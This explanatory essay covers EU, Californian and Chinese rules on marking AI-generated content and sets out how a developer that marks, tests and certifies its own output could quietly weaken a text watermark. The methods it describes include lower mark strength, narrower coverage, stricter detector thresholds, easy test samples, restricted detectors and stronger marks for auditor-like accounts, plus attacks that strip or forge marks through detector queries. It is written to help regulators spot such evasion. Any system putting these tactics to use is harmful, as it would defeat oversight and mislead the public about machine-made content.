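# Regulating AI developers who mark, test and certify their own output

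## How AI content is marked and who checks the marks

Marking AI-generated content means attaching a machine-readable sign to a text, image, recording or video so that software can later tell that an AI system made it. A few companies began doing this voluntarily, and several governments have since required it by law. China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025, and those of the European Union and California began to apply on 2 August 2026. The duty falls mostly on the developer, the company that builds a generative AI system and puts it on the market (EU law calls it the provider). Lawmakers want people to have a way to find out whether a machine made a picture or an article, since looking closely is becoming less reliable.

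An invisible mark on AI content is harder to inspect than most product labels because reading it requires a special tool, usually built by the company that designed the mark. Depending on the law, the same company may also decide how to test the mark and write the report on the results. How much this matters depends on what the mark consists of and what a person needs to read it.

### Provenance metadata and watermarks

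Provenance metadata is a digitally signed note inside a file that records how the file was made. The usual format is an open standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera manufacturers use it, and so does Anthropic, which attaches such a note to the image files that its Claude models produce. The developer signs the note with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm, without the developer's help, that the note is genuine and unaltered. But the note is stored alongside the content in the file, so a screenshot doesn't capture it, and converting or re-saving the file can remove it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

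A watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture, it is a pattern of pixel changes too slight for people to see. A detector, the tool that reports whether content carries a given mark, looks for that pattern. Text is harder to watermark because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

Anthropic's public explanation *How Claude’s text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes one way to mark AI-written text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, both "overcast" and "grey" would do. Normally a random number decides between them. With the watermark on, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The choice still looks random to a reader, and the model never picks a word it would not have considered anyway. Someone with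 the key can later check whether the words follow the pattern the key would produce.

Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but anyone who knew pi and saw the list of moves could work out where they came from. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and belongs to a family that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic reports that its internal testing found no effect on quality, though 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All* objects that a choice like "grey" over "overcast" is not always low-stakes.

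Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* notes that "a watermark can only hide in freedom the model already has." After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect the choice. Factual prose therefore carries a weaker watermark than a short story does, and computer code generally carries a weaker one still. If Claude corrects only the grammar in a human's essay, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, which may be too few to detect. The settings that control how randomly the model picks its words seem to impose a similar limit. Anthropic warns that, for six older models, text may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes these settings.

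### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

A simpler scheme than Anthropic's shows how the statistics work. The key assigns each candidate word a hidden 0 or 1, in effect at random, and the assignment depends on the words just before it. When the model rates two words as equally good, the software picks the one with the 1, or picks at random if both have the same number. The chosen word therefore carries a 1 three times out of four. Where only one word makes sense, that word carries a 1 half the time, as does any word a human writes. So if 40% of the words in a passage were chosen from two equally good options, about 60% of all its words will carry a 1, compared with 50% in human writing. The detector uses the key to count the 1s.

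Suppose a detector counts each word as a one or a zero, and marked text contains more ones. An unmarked passage of 200 words contains about 100 ones, with a standard deviation of 7, and about one such passage in a hundred reaches 117 or more by chance. A developer that sets the detector to flag counts of 117 or more therefore accepts a false positive rate of about 1%, which is the share of unmarked content wrongly reported as marked. Marked passages of the same length average 120 ones with a similar spread, so only about 69% of them reach 117. This is the detection rate, the share of marked content that the detector recognises.

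The same arithmetic gives the figures for other lengths and other kinds of text, and for a stricter developer who will tolerate only one false positive in ten thousand:

| Length of passage | Words that were free choices | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 40% | 69% | 17% |
| 800 words | 40% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 200 words | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
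| 800 words | 10% | 19% | 1% |

The two right-hand columns show the same mark and differ only in the detection threshold the developer set. The gap between the top and bottom halves of the table comes entirely from the type of text chosen for testing. A developer using this watermark could truthfully report a detection rate above 99.9% or one of 5%, so a regulator can learn very little from a rate reported without the false positive rate and the length and type of text tested.

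A developer can have good reasons to set a high threshold for flagging text as AI-written. Suppose a detector with a 1% false positive rate checks 10,000 short student essays, 500 of them written by the AI. It catches about 345 of the 500 but also flags about 95 of the 9,500 that students wrote themselves, so more than a fifth of the flagged essays are false positives. A developer who wants to wrongly flag fewer students will raise the threshold, and the detector will then catch fewer of the 500.

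Anthropic says that confidence rises with the length of the text and that short samples work badly, but neither of its two documents gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. According to Anthropic, a positive result indicates that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. A negative result proves little, since the text might come from another company's model with a different key, or somebody might have paraphrased what Claude wrote.

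The key also makes the mark hard for outsiders to check. Signed metadata uses one key to sign and a different, public key to verify, but a watermark of Claude's type uses the same secret key to write the mark and to read it. Anyone with that key could forge the mark on text that Claude didn't produce, or find the words that carry the mark and change them. A developer therefore has a good security reason to keep the key and run the detector itself. But this means outsiders can learn how well the mark works only through a detector the developer controls or from the developer's own figures.

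### Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to put a machine-readable mark on the synthetic audio, images, video and text that their systems produce, and to make that output detectable as artificial. The European Commission (2026), in guidelines of 20 July, treats marking and detection as separate duties, so a developer that marks everything but gives nobody the means to detect the marks is in breach.

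The rule does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing, does not change the substance of the user's material, or is authorised by law for use against crime. The Commission also interprets the rule as excluding source code, single words, captions, and machine-to-machine messages that no person sees.

Article 50(2) requires the technical solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and the Commission's guidelines define each term. A reliable solution accurately distinguishes the system's output from other content under nominal conditions, when nobody has altered the content. A robust solution does so after common alterations, such as compression, and after deliberate attacks. An interoperable solution works across different companies' systems, whichever marking technique each uses. Effectiveness is the broadest requirement, because the solution must detect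 its own marks and so let people distinguish the system's output from everything else.

The definitions set no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate, and the Article requires the four qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, the type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission has narrowed this qualification somewhat by treating feasibility as objective, so a company cannot rely on its own lack of money or staff. Every developer must also keep adapting its marks as the state of the art moves, but none has to adopt a technique that is still experimental or not yet on the market. To prove that a mark is too weak, a regulator therefore has to show what a normal mark would have achieved on the same kind of content, which requires comparable measurements from several companies.

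The marking obligation has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market four more months. That period ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) reported that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Output from older systems must now carry the same marks as output from new ones. Content generated before 2 August needs no mark.

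A developer that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger ones the EU calls small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

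Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products sold in the EU comply with the law, are mainly responsible for enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint, which any affected person may file. The biggest developers, however, will mostly deal with the European Commission's AI Office. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the AI Office is the competent authority where one company supplies both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, and where the system forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Anthropic signed the EU's code on marking as a provider of both models and systems, so its Claude products presumably fall under the AI Office.

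### What the Code of Practice leaves to the developer

Article 50(2) is short, and most of the working detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, dated 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants, and the Commission plans to review the code at least every two years. Signing is voluntary. By Anthropic's count, around 190 organisations had signed, and the Commission named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the part that concerns developers.

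Signing the Code changes how the authorities supervise a company, though it does not prove compliance. They will concentrate on whether a signatory has carried out the Code's measures. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets the law, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's one by one, and can expect more requests for information. The authorities may also count a signatory's commitments in its favour when they set a fine. So where the Code gives the developer a choice, the authorities will probably accept whatever the developer chose, unless the result is plainly bad. The Code uses "will" for measures that signatories must carry out, and "may" and "encouraged" for optional ones.

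Measure 1.1 is based on the premise that no single technique currently meets all four requirements. Signatories must therefore apply at least two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, to images, audio, video and text inside a file format such as PDF. The watermark may survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. Free-form text, such as text in a chat window or on a web page, cannot carry metadata, so one layer is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark, because current techniques cannot mark it with even basic reliability. Free-form text thus depends entirely on a watermark, which is weakest in factual prose and can be read only with the developer's key. A company may also keep logs or digital fingerprints of its output, but these are not sufficient alone.

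A signatory may depart from the two layers if it can prove to the authorities that another technique works at least as well. Under the Code, signatories are expected to use recognised benchmarks to prove this. Until those benchmarks exist, they may use documented internal testing, subject to the authorities' review.

Signatories must offer a free detection mechanism for every marking technique they use, though companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. They can publish a specification that lets others build a detector, release software, or run a cloud service. If the general public may see the content, the public must in principle have access to the detector.

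Free-form text is again the exception. Under Sub-measure 2.1.2, a signatory may restrict its text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, on the ground that weak results could mislead ordinary users. The restriction is meant to last only until better methods become the state of the art, but it has no end date. Anthropic has chosen this option. Its free file checker is open to everybody, but its text detector is in private preview, and organisations request access through a form. The Code's reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, given how many honest students the detector in the example above wrongly flagged. But the restriction also means that someone who suspects that a chatbot wrote a letter cannot use the detector to check, and that far fewer people can notice if it starts to miss more AI text than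 it used to.

Measure 3.2 calls for "low error rates" in tests on varied samples, including both the company's own marked output and other content, but sets no figure. The Code's glossary defines the error rate as the probability that the detector misclassifies content as AI-generated, which covers false positives but not misses. The main text does require accuracy in detecting the mark, so a careful company would measure both, but a careless or calculating one could cite the glossary to justify measuring only false positives.

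Measure 3.3 of the Code covers robustness to typical processing and to deliberate attacks. The Code lists the typical processing that a mark must withstand: recompression, cropping, screenshots, changes of file format, paraphrase, translation into another language and back, and printing a picture and scanning it back in. It does not specify the severity of each operation, although cropping, for example, can remove 5% of an image or 80%. For deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto somebody else's content, the signatory chooses which ones to consider as "plausible real-world threats" given the type of content and mark. Because the developer knows its own watermark best, it is well placed to pick the attacks that matter, but also to pick the ones its watermark survives.

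Measure 4.2 requires testing before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards, under conditions representative of real-world use. Until the AI Office endorses common methods, signatories test and report according to internal benchmarks and industry best practice. They may involve independent experts or test in one of the AI Act's sandboxes, which are trial schemes supervised by regulators, but the measure requires neither.

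*What the authorities see.* Under Measure 4.4, signatories provide documentation and access to their marking and detection solutions when an authority makes a reasoned request and needs the material for its task. This documentation is the description required by Measure 4.1, which sets out "at a high-level" how the company has implemented the Code. Measure 4.2 requires signatories to report on performance but does not specify to whom, and Measure 4.4 does not mention the test results separately. An authority could presumably still request them, since the AI Act and the EU's general law on market surveillance give it powers of its own. Access to the detector is probably more useful to it than any of the documents, because it can then run its own tests. It needs no reasoned request to do so, since Sub-measure 2.1.1 gives market surveillance authorities free use of the detector with no limit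 on the number of queries, though the company may apply access controls for free-form text.

### California and China

California's law is narrower than the EU's and in some respects firmer. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) covers anyone who creates a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has over a million monthly visitors or users. An amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), postponed the start from January to August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms the first requirements are now in force. Companies below the threshold are exempt, whereas the EU's duty applies to developers of every size.

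In California, a covered company must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system generates, and must give users the option of adding a visible one. It must also offer a free detection tool that lets users assess whether an image, video or recording came from its own system and displays any provenance data it finds. The hidden disclosure and detection tool requirements don't cover text, so a watermark like the one Anthropic built for Claude's prose falls under the EU rule but not California's. California is stricter on licensing. According to the National Law Review, a covered company that knows a licensee has dropped the required disclosures must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

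California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance is a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a full year would cost $1.825 million. That is much less than the EU's maximum fine for a large company, but it can exceed the maximum for a small one. California's threshold is based on users, not sales, so the law can apply to small companies, and one with a turnover of €20 million faces an EU maximum of only €600,000. A daily penalty does have one advantage over a maximum fine, because the company can work out what each further week of delay will cost. Like the EU, California has the company build both the mark and the tool that detects it.

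China's model is more prescriptive. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, along with a compulsory national standard, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. The EU requires a solution that is effective and robust, while the Chinese standard specifies the label itself. On an image, for example, the height of the characters must be at least 5% of the length of the shorter side. Files must also carry a hidden label in their metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms that distribute content must look for the hidden label and tell their users whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. An inspector can check most of this without the developer's help by measuring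 the visible label and reading the file's metadata. However, a screenshot removes the compulsory hidden label because it is stored as metadata.

### Five jobs in one company

The EU's Code allows one company to make the product, the mark and the detector, run the tests, and write the report on them. Anthropic comes close to this with Claude's text. It trains the model, holds the key, decides who may use the detector, and is responsible under the Code for testing the result and reporting on it. The underlying technique came from Google DeepMind, but the key and the detector are Anthropic's own.

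The European Commission's Code lets a developer pass some of this work to others. A developer can buy a watermark from a specialist or use the one that comes with someone else's model. It can also share a detector with other signatories or have independent experts do the testing. In each case the developer decides whether to use an outsider and which one, and it stays legally responsible for the result.

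Even when a company buys a watermark from outside, the watermark's maker may also be the one who tests it. Suppose a small image company licenses a watermark from a specialist vendor. Under Measure 4.2, the image company may rely on the vendor's own test results, provided the watermark meets the Code's requirements. The vendor would then have designed the mark, built the detector and measured how well the two work together. The image company, which would have to pay for a better watermark, would pass on the vendor's figures.

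## How a developer can weaken its own mark, and how that shows

A developer that marks and tests its own output can make the mark harder to detect and still claim to comply. Doing this deliberately is called strategic weakening. It seldom requires anything that looks like cheating, because every developer has to decide how strong its watermark is, which products and countries it covers, how strong the evidence must be before the detector reports a mark, which samples to test and who may use the detector. A dishonest developer could also mark some customers' output better than others'. Anyone can check some of these choices by reading a help page, but others are very hard to detect without the key.

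### Turning down the strength

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the kind of text watermark that is easiest to calculate with. As in the earlier scheme of hidden 0s and 1s, the key splits the vocabulary into two lists at each step. But here the software slightly raises the scores of the words on one list, the favoured words, before the model picks a word.

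Suppose the favoured list is always a secret half of the vocabulary. About 50% of the words in human writing will then be on the list by chance. In a human passage of *n* words, the number on the list has an average of *n*/2 and a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If a share *p* of the words in marked text are on the list, its average score is 2(*p* − ½)√*n* standard deviations above chance. Suppose also that the developer reports a mark only at a score of four or more, which fewer than one human passage in 20,000 reaches. The average marked passage reaches that score at 400 words if *p* is 60%, and at 1,600 words if *p* is 55%. The length needed is 4/(*p* − ½)², so halving the bias (*p* − ½) quadruples it.

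| Share of words from the secret half | Words needed for an average score of four | Detection rate for 400 words, threshold of four | Detection rate for 400 words, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 52% | 95% |
| 57.5% | about 710 | 17% | 75% |
| 55% | 1,600 | 2.5% | 36% |
| 52.5% | 6,400 | 0.2% | 9% |

No reader would notice the change from 60% to 55%. In a 400-word article, about 20 more words come from the other half of the vocabulary, and all of them were already plausible choices for the model. But at the strict threshold, the share of such articles that the detector catches falls from half to one in 40.

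Commercial watermarks work differently but have similar settings. SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark, draws several candidate words and picks one through a knockout tournament in which the key decides each match. The number of rounds sets the watermark's strength. Nemecek and colleagues also list a cut-off for predictable text. The software doesn't mark text when the model's choice of words falls below it, so a developer that raises the cut-off marks less text. Neither Google nor Anthropic has disclosed its cut-off.

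OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. 樊 (Fan) (2026) interviewed Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, and reports a simplified example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. A model is equally likely to say that the weather is "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so each word still has a 50% chance on average, but any single key favors one of them. Moving the 70% closer to 50% weakens the signal. According to Li, a stronger signal generally leaves the model less free to vary its answers, and textGrain sets an explicit limit on that loss.

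When a watermark uses one fixed key, a user who asks the same question repeatedly gets answers that are more alike than they would otherwise be. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a watermark that deals with this by choosing one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. Mistral can also mix in private random noise, which makes answers more varied but the watermark slightly harder to detect. A developer that chose a low setting for its mark could truthfully say that it did so to give users more varied answers.

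Outsiders without the key can hardly measure a watermark's strength. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark using only prompts and responses. The test, which other researchers had published, asks a model to copy a short sentence containing a run of digits and then choose one of four words, such as names of fruit. The watermark depends on the words just before the choice, so changing the digits should shift a marked model's favourite fruit in the same direction across many differently worded sentences. An unmarked model should not show this pattern.

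The test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten configurations, although Anthropic lists the model as marked. It did detect SynthID-Text on a small open model with similar numbers of samples. Desyatirikov used the open model to show how a marked model could go undetected. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the few tokens just before it have already appeared together earlier in the text, and one line of code determines whether the user's prompt counts as earlier text. If the prompt counts, the software skips the word that the test measures, even though the rest of the response is fully marked. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

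Taking more samples did not make up for a faint mark. On the open model, a watermark with a single tournament key went largely undetected even at 1,000 samples for each combination of sentence and digits. With two keys, ten samples were enough to detect it every time.

A redesigned test got further. The share of responses in which Fable picked its favourite word varied by 57 percentage points between digit patterns, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some patterns far more than others, which broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a shift of 59 points under a similar prompt. However, after Anthropic added a watermark to the two comparison models, one of them developed a shift as large as Fable's, which suggests that the watermark caused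 the shift. A patient outsider can therefore perhaps tell that a model probably carries a mark, but not how strong the mark is, and failing to find one proves little.

### Marking fewer products, countries and files

Coverage is easier to check, at least where the developer publishes it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed the EU's Code, made different choices about marking text. Anthropic marks text from supported models worldwide, in its own apps, through its programming interface (API) and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Users can't turn the watermark off.

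OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, describes a phased approach. Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* reports that, over the following weeks, text from ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex would start to carry a watermark for "eligible" EU users on every plan. Outside the EU, nothing changes by default. For API customers everywhere, the watermark is off by default, but they can switch it on for some models. OpenAI's documents do not specify which models these are or what makes ChatGPT or Codex output eligible. The company says that starting in one region leaves it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback."

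A review that somebody in Toronto writes with ChatGPT and posts on a French website therefore carries no watermark. The AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output in the EU, so watermarking text only for users in the EU may leave out some text that the law covers. A detector would return "no watermark found" for the Toronto review, as it would for a human-written review or one with a mark too faint to detect.

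A company that builds a product on OpenAI's model has its own duty under Article 50(2), and OpenAI says its API switch lets customers decide how watermarking fits their obligations. That is a fair division of labour if customers know about the switch and the duty, but many will probably leave the default as it is.

Covering everything has drawbacks too. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark can end up in an email that the user wrote and Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. Keeping the mark off people's own writing would therefore be an honest reason to cover less. Still, anyone judging a "not found" result needs to know the coverage on the day the text was generated, and that changes quickly. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as unmarked. By 8 November, according to Desyatirikov,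 it listed both as marked.

The most detailed survey of how widely image generators mark their output predates the EU's marking duty. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 popular image generators. Ten came from companies that run their own model, 15 used someone else's model through an API, ten were open models or small apps on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and 15 sold other companies' models under their own name. The researchers generated at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at a McDonald's. They then looked for marks in the metadata, ran the detectors they could find, and read the companies' documentation and code.

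Of the 50 systems, 19 (38%) had some machine-readable mark. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Five of the 19 watermarked only some of their images, so about 28% of the systems marked consistently. Nine systems (18%) put a visible label on the deepfake, but five of those let the user remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The other four are the 8% reported in the study's abstract.

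Marks were often missing from apps built on another company's model. Eight of the ten companies with their own model marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models power many of those apps, use an open-source watermark in some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find it in many of the apps. An outsider cannot tell whether an app maker removed the watermark, never switched it on or lost it when converting the file. The researchers say they may have missed unusual marks and may have stripped some metadata when saving images from apps without a download button. The study measured marking before the law required it, so it is a baseline for later tests and does not show that anyone broke the law.

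### Raising the threshold

A developer can also leave the watermark unchanged and make the detector stricter. In the table above, this cuts the detection rate for a full-strength mark from 95% to 52%.

A strict threshold and a faint watermark look the same to a user, because either one makes the detector miss text that the model wrote. Someone with access to the detector can tell them apart by also submitting passages that people wrote long before language models existed, such as old newspaper articles. A detector set to 1% false positives will flag about 100 out of 10,000 such passages of 400 words, while one set to a score of four will usually flag none. If the detector often misses the model's text and flags almost none of the old passages, the threshold is probably strict. If it misses just as often but flags about 100 old passages, the mark is probably faint, or the model had few word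 choices in the text it wrote.

Telling a weak mark from a high detection threshold takes thousands of queries because most detectors give only a yes or a no. OpenAI's detector, for example, reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. Nemecek and colleagues ask developers to provide a detector that returns a confidence score. Testing a few dozen passages would then show whether marked text scores low or the threshold is set high.

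A change to the threshold is also easier to hide from an inspector than a change to the strength. Published text keeps the mark it received when the model wrote it, so a developer that turned the strength down last year can't repair last year's text. The threshold is a single setting in the detector, and changing it affects the detector's results for everything the model has ever written. The developer can therefore change it back the day before an inspection, and only a dated record of earlier results on the same samples would reveal the change.

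### Choosing easy samples

OpenAI's results show how much the choice of test material can affect detection rates. At a target of 1% false positives, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where the wording is less flexible, though Rijo notes that the text of OpenAI's page gives no percentages for these. A developer could therefore truthfully report 95% detection after testing only 400-token psychology passages.

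Editing affects detection as much as subject does. 樊 reports that when people or software replaced 10% of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66%, and when they replaced 25%, it fell to 17%. The Code requires marks to survive paraphrase but does not say how heavy the paraphrase should be, so a developer could test with light paraphrase and pass. OpenAI published the unflattering figures alongside the good ones, as a regulator would want every developer to do.

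Watermarks are even harder to detect in code. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, detection on code was close to chance. The Commission's guidelines leave source code outside the marking duty, so weak detection there is not a breach. But a company whose customers mainly write software could test its watermark on short stories and publish a figure that has little to do with what its customers generate.

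Li told 樊 that the settings OpenAI tuned for English can't simply be reused for Chinese, because the vocabulary and statistics of the language differ, and that the budget needs tuning again. The EU has 24 official languages, and Nemecek and colleagues found no company that reports detection rates by language, so a developer might mark English well and Estonian badly without anyone outside noticing.

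Two rival developers have each run their own tests and ranked their own watermark at or near the top, and their rankings seem to conflict. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures. Mistral says that its watermark caught 91–95% of 256-token passages at a target of 0.1% false positives, ahead of comparable versions of both SynthID-Text and textGrain. Both could be right, because Mistral compared the methods at an equal loss of variety between answers, and a different setting, length or subject might change the order.

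An outsider can spot this kind of weakening only by comparing the published sample with the product's real use in subject, language and amount of editing.

### A detector that is missing, closed or out of date

The easiest weakness to see is the lack of a detector. In August 2026, soon after the EU and California rules began to apply, the news outlet Indicator and the human-rights organisation WITNESS looked for the detectors of 13 companies and tested those they found. They chose companies with more than a million monthly users, California's threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok, as well as makers of AI voices, songs and video presenters. They left out Anthropic because Claude does not generate photorealistic images or video.

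Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Indicator calls this an apparent breach of the law. That looks right for California, whose rule allowed no extra time, but in the EU the transition period for older systems was still running. The two organisations ran 243 tests, and only one of the companies with a detector had a tool that recognised every image its own generator had made.

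A detector's failure to flag an AI-generated image is harder to interpret than the lack of a detector. The generator may not have marked the image, the download may have stripped the mark, or the detector's threshold may be too high. Indicator and WITNESS tested the whole process, from generation to detection. Such a test reflects what a journalist would experience, but it can't show which step failed, and each failure has a different remedy.

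The public mostly cannot test text for watermarks. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule* that big technology companies are struggling to let people check whether their tools wrote a text. EUobserver published the article on 2 December, the day the transition period ended. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the idea behind Claude's watermark and used to work at OpenAI, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools. Like Anthropic, OpenAI restricts its text detector. It decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use the tool, and keeps it off the public web, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

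Developers also have a security reason to keep detectors private. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes attacks in which somebody repeatedly queries a public detector and uses its answers to remove a watermark or forge one on another person's text. The same paper proposes publishing one of two keys and keeping the other private, so a detector need not be completely secret to be safe. Even an open detector may provide weaker evidence than it seems to. Google runs the detector for its SynthID marks as a portal, and *VOW* (2026) notes that an auditor who uploads a document there reveals its contents to Google and cannot independently verify the answer.

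A developer can weaken its mark without changing it by restricting access to the detector, because fewer people can then check for the mark or notice its faults. It can also choose who tests the mark. If a researcher published an embarrassingly low detection rate, the developer might delay their next application for access. Evidence of this would appear in the list of approved organisations and the waiting times, if the developer publishes them.

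Detectors can also go out of date. If a developer changes its key with each new model and the detector stops checking the old keys, text that once tested positive will test negative. The developer can give a sound statistical reason for dropping old keys. If a detector tries ten keys and each has a 1% chance of a false positive, nearly 10% of human passages will match at least one of them. To keep the total at 1%, the developer has to raise the threshold for every key, which makes current text harder to detect. Anyone with access to the detector can easily find out whether a key has been dropped by saving marked samples with their dates and submitting them again a year later.

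### Better marks for accounts that look like auditors

A car maker can program an engine to run cleanly only when it detects an emissions test, and regulators call such a feature a defeat device. A developer could similarly apply a full-strength watermark only to accounts that look like an auditor's. The marking software runs afresh for each request, and OpenAI's API already lets each customer turn the watermark on or off, so using different settings for different accounts would need little new engineering. The developer might identify an auditor by a ministry's email address, a place on the list of approved detector users, or a habit of sending the same short prompt hundreds of times. Even without a rule that mentions auditors, giving public-sector customers the full-strength watermark and everybody else a weaker one would have the same effect.

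An auditor who generates samples through such an account will find nothing wrong. The difference appears only when someone compares those samples with text from ordinary accounts that have no visible link to the regulator, which is the reason for unannounced spot checks. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no external test can establish whether a company uses one key for all customers or a separate key for each.

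Some proposed audit methods would make the trick easier. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) describes how an accredited auditor could recognise marked text without holding the key. The auditor asks the developer's model for two sets of samples, one with the watermark on and one with it off, and checks which set a suspicious text resembles more. This protects the key, but the developer provides the switch for turning the watermark on and off, so it knows which requests come from the auditor.

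Nobody seems to have caught an AI developer favouring auditors in this way. That is weak reassurance, because neither Desyatirikov nor Rijsbosch and colleagues compared different kinds of account. Accounts will also often differ for innocent reasons, since developers release features gradually, test variants on some users and agree special terms with large customers.

### Innocent reasons, and why intent is hard to prove

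Most of these weaknesses can arise without any intent to evade the law, and the most common innocent cause is the text itself. In the earlier scheme of hidden 0s and 1s, text with 40% free choices contains 60% ones. If a regulator measures 55%, the passage may have been factual, with only 20% of its words free choices, or 40% may have been free choices and the developer may have told the software to use the key on only half of them. Both cases give 55%, so the regulator cannot tell them apart however much text it measures.

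Someone with both the key and the model could count only the words for which the model had more than one plausible option, and so tell whether the developer had weakened its watermark. An outsider can give several companies' models the same prompts and compare the results, but this is weaker evidence because one model's word choices may be more predictable than another's. An outsider can also repeat the prompts every month. A drop in the watermark's strength just after a successful inspection would be suspicious, but developers replace their models often, and a new model may leave less room for a watermark.

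A developer may also weaken or omit its mark for an honest reason, to save computation or keep its service fast. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that watermarking an image during generation takes more computation than adding metadata afterwards, and that small app makers often choose metadata or no mark at all. A text watermark has to work with the techniques a developer uses to speed up its service. Mistral designed its watermark to work with speculative decoding, in which a faster process drafts several words ahead and the main model checks them. A developer whose watermark slowed this down might leave the watermark off its fastest product for that reason alone.

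People who upload confidential documents to a company's detector have to trust the company with the contents, which is a good reason to keep few records of uploads but a poor reason to use a weak watermark. The published version of SynthID-Text puts no information about the user into the text, and making the watermark stronger does not change that. After Anthropic's announcement in August, many users nevertheless suspected that the watermark could identify them, and Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of cancelled subscriptions. A developer might weaken its watermark to calm its customers, even though this would not improve their privacy.

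A developer can more plausibly cite quality as a reason to weaken its watermark on code than on prose. On the two open models that Nemecek and colleagues tested, watermarking changed prose no more than changing the random seed did. It lowered one model's code correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. This gives some support to a developer that marks code lightly or not at all. A developer that uses quality to justify a faint watermark on essays should have to produce its own measurements, ideally pairs of answers from the same model with the watermark on and off. Neither Google nor Anthropic has released such pairs.

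Output alone can show that a developer's mark is weaker than the marks other companies achieve on the same kind of text. To prove that somebody weakened it deliberately, a regulator needs the company's internal records, including the history of the strength and threshold settings, who changed them and when, and the results of the developer's unpublished tests. An email asking for a lower setting because customers dislike the watermark would be better evidence of intent than a large sample of output. The high-level documentation that the Code requires would not show whether the choice was deliberate, so a regulator would need to use its own legal powers to get these records.

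## Working out whether weakening the mark pays

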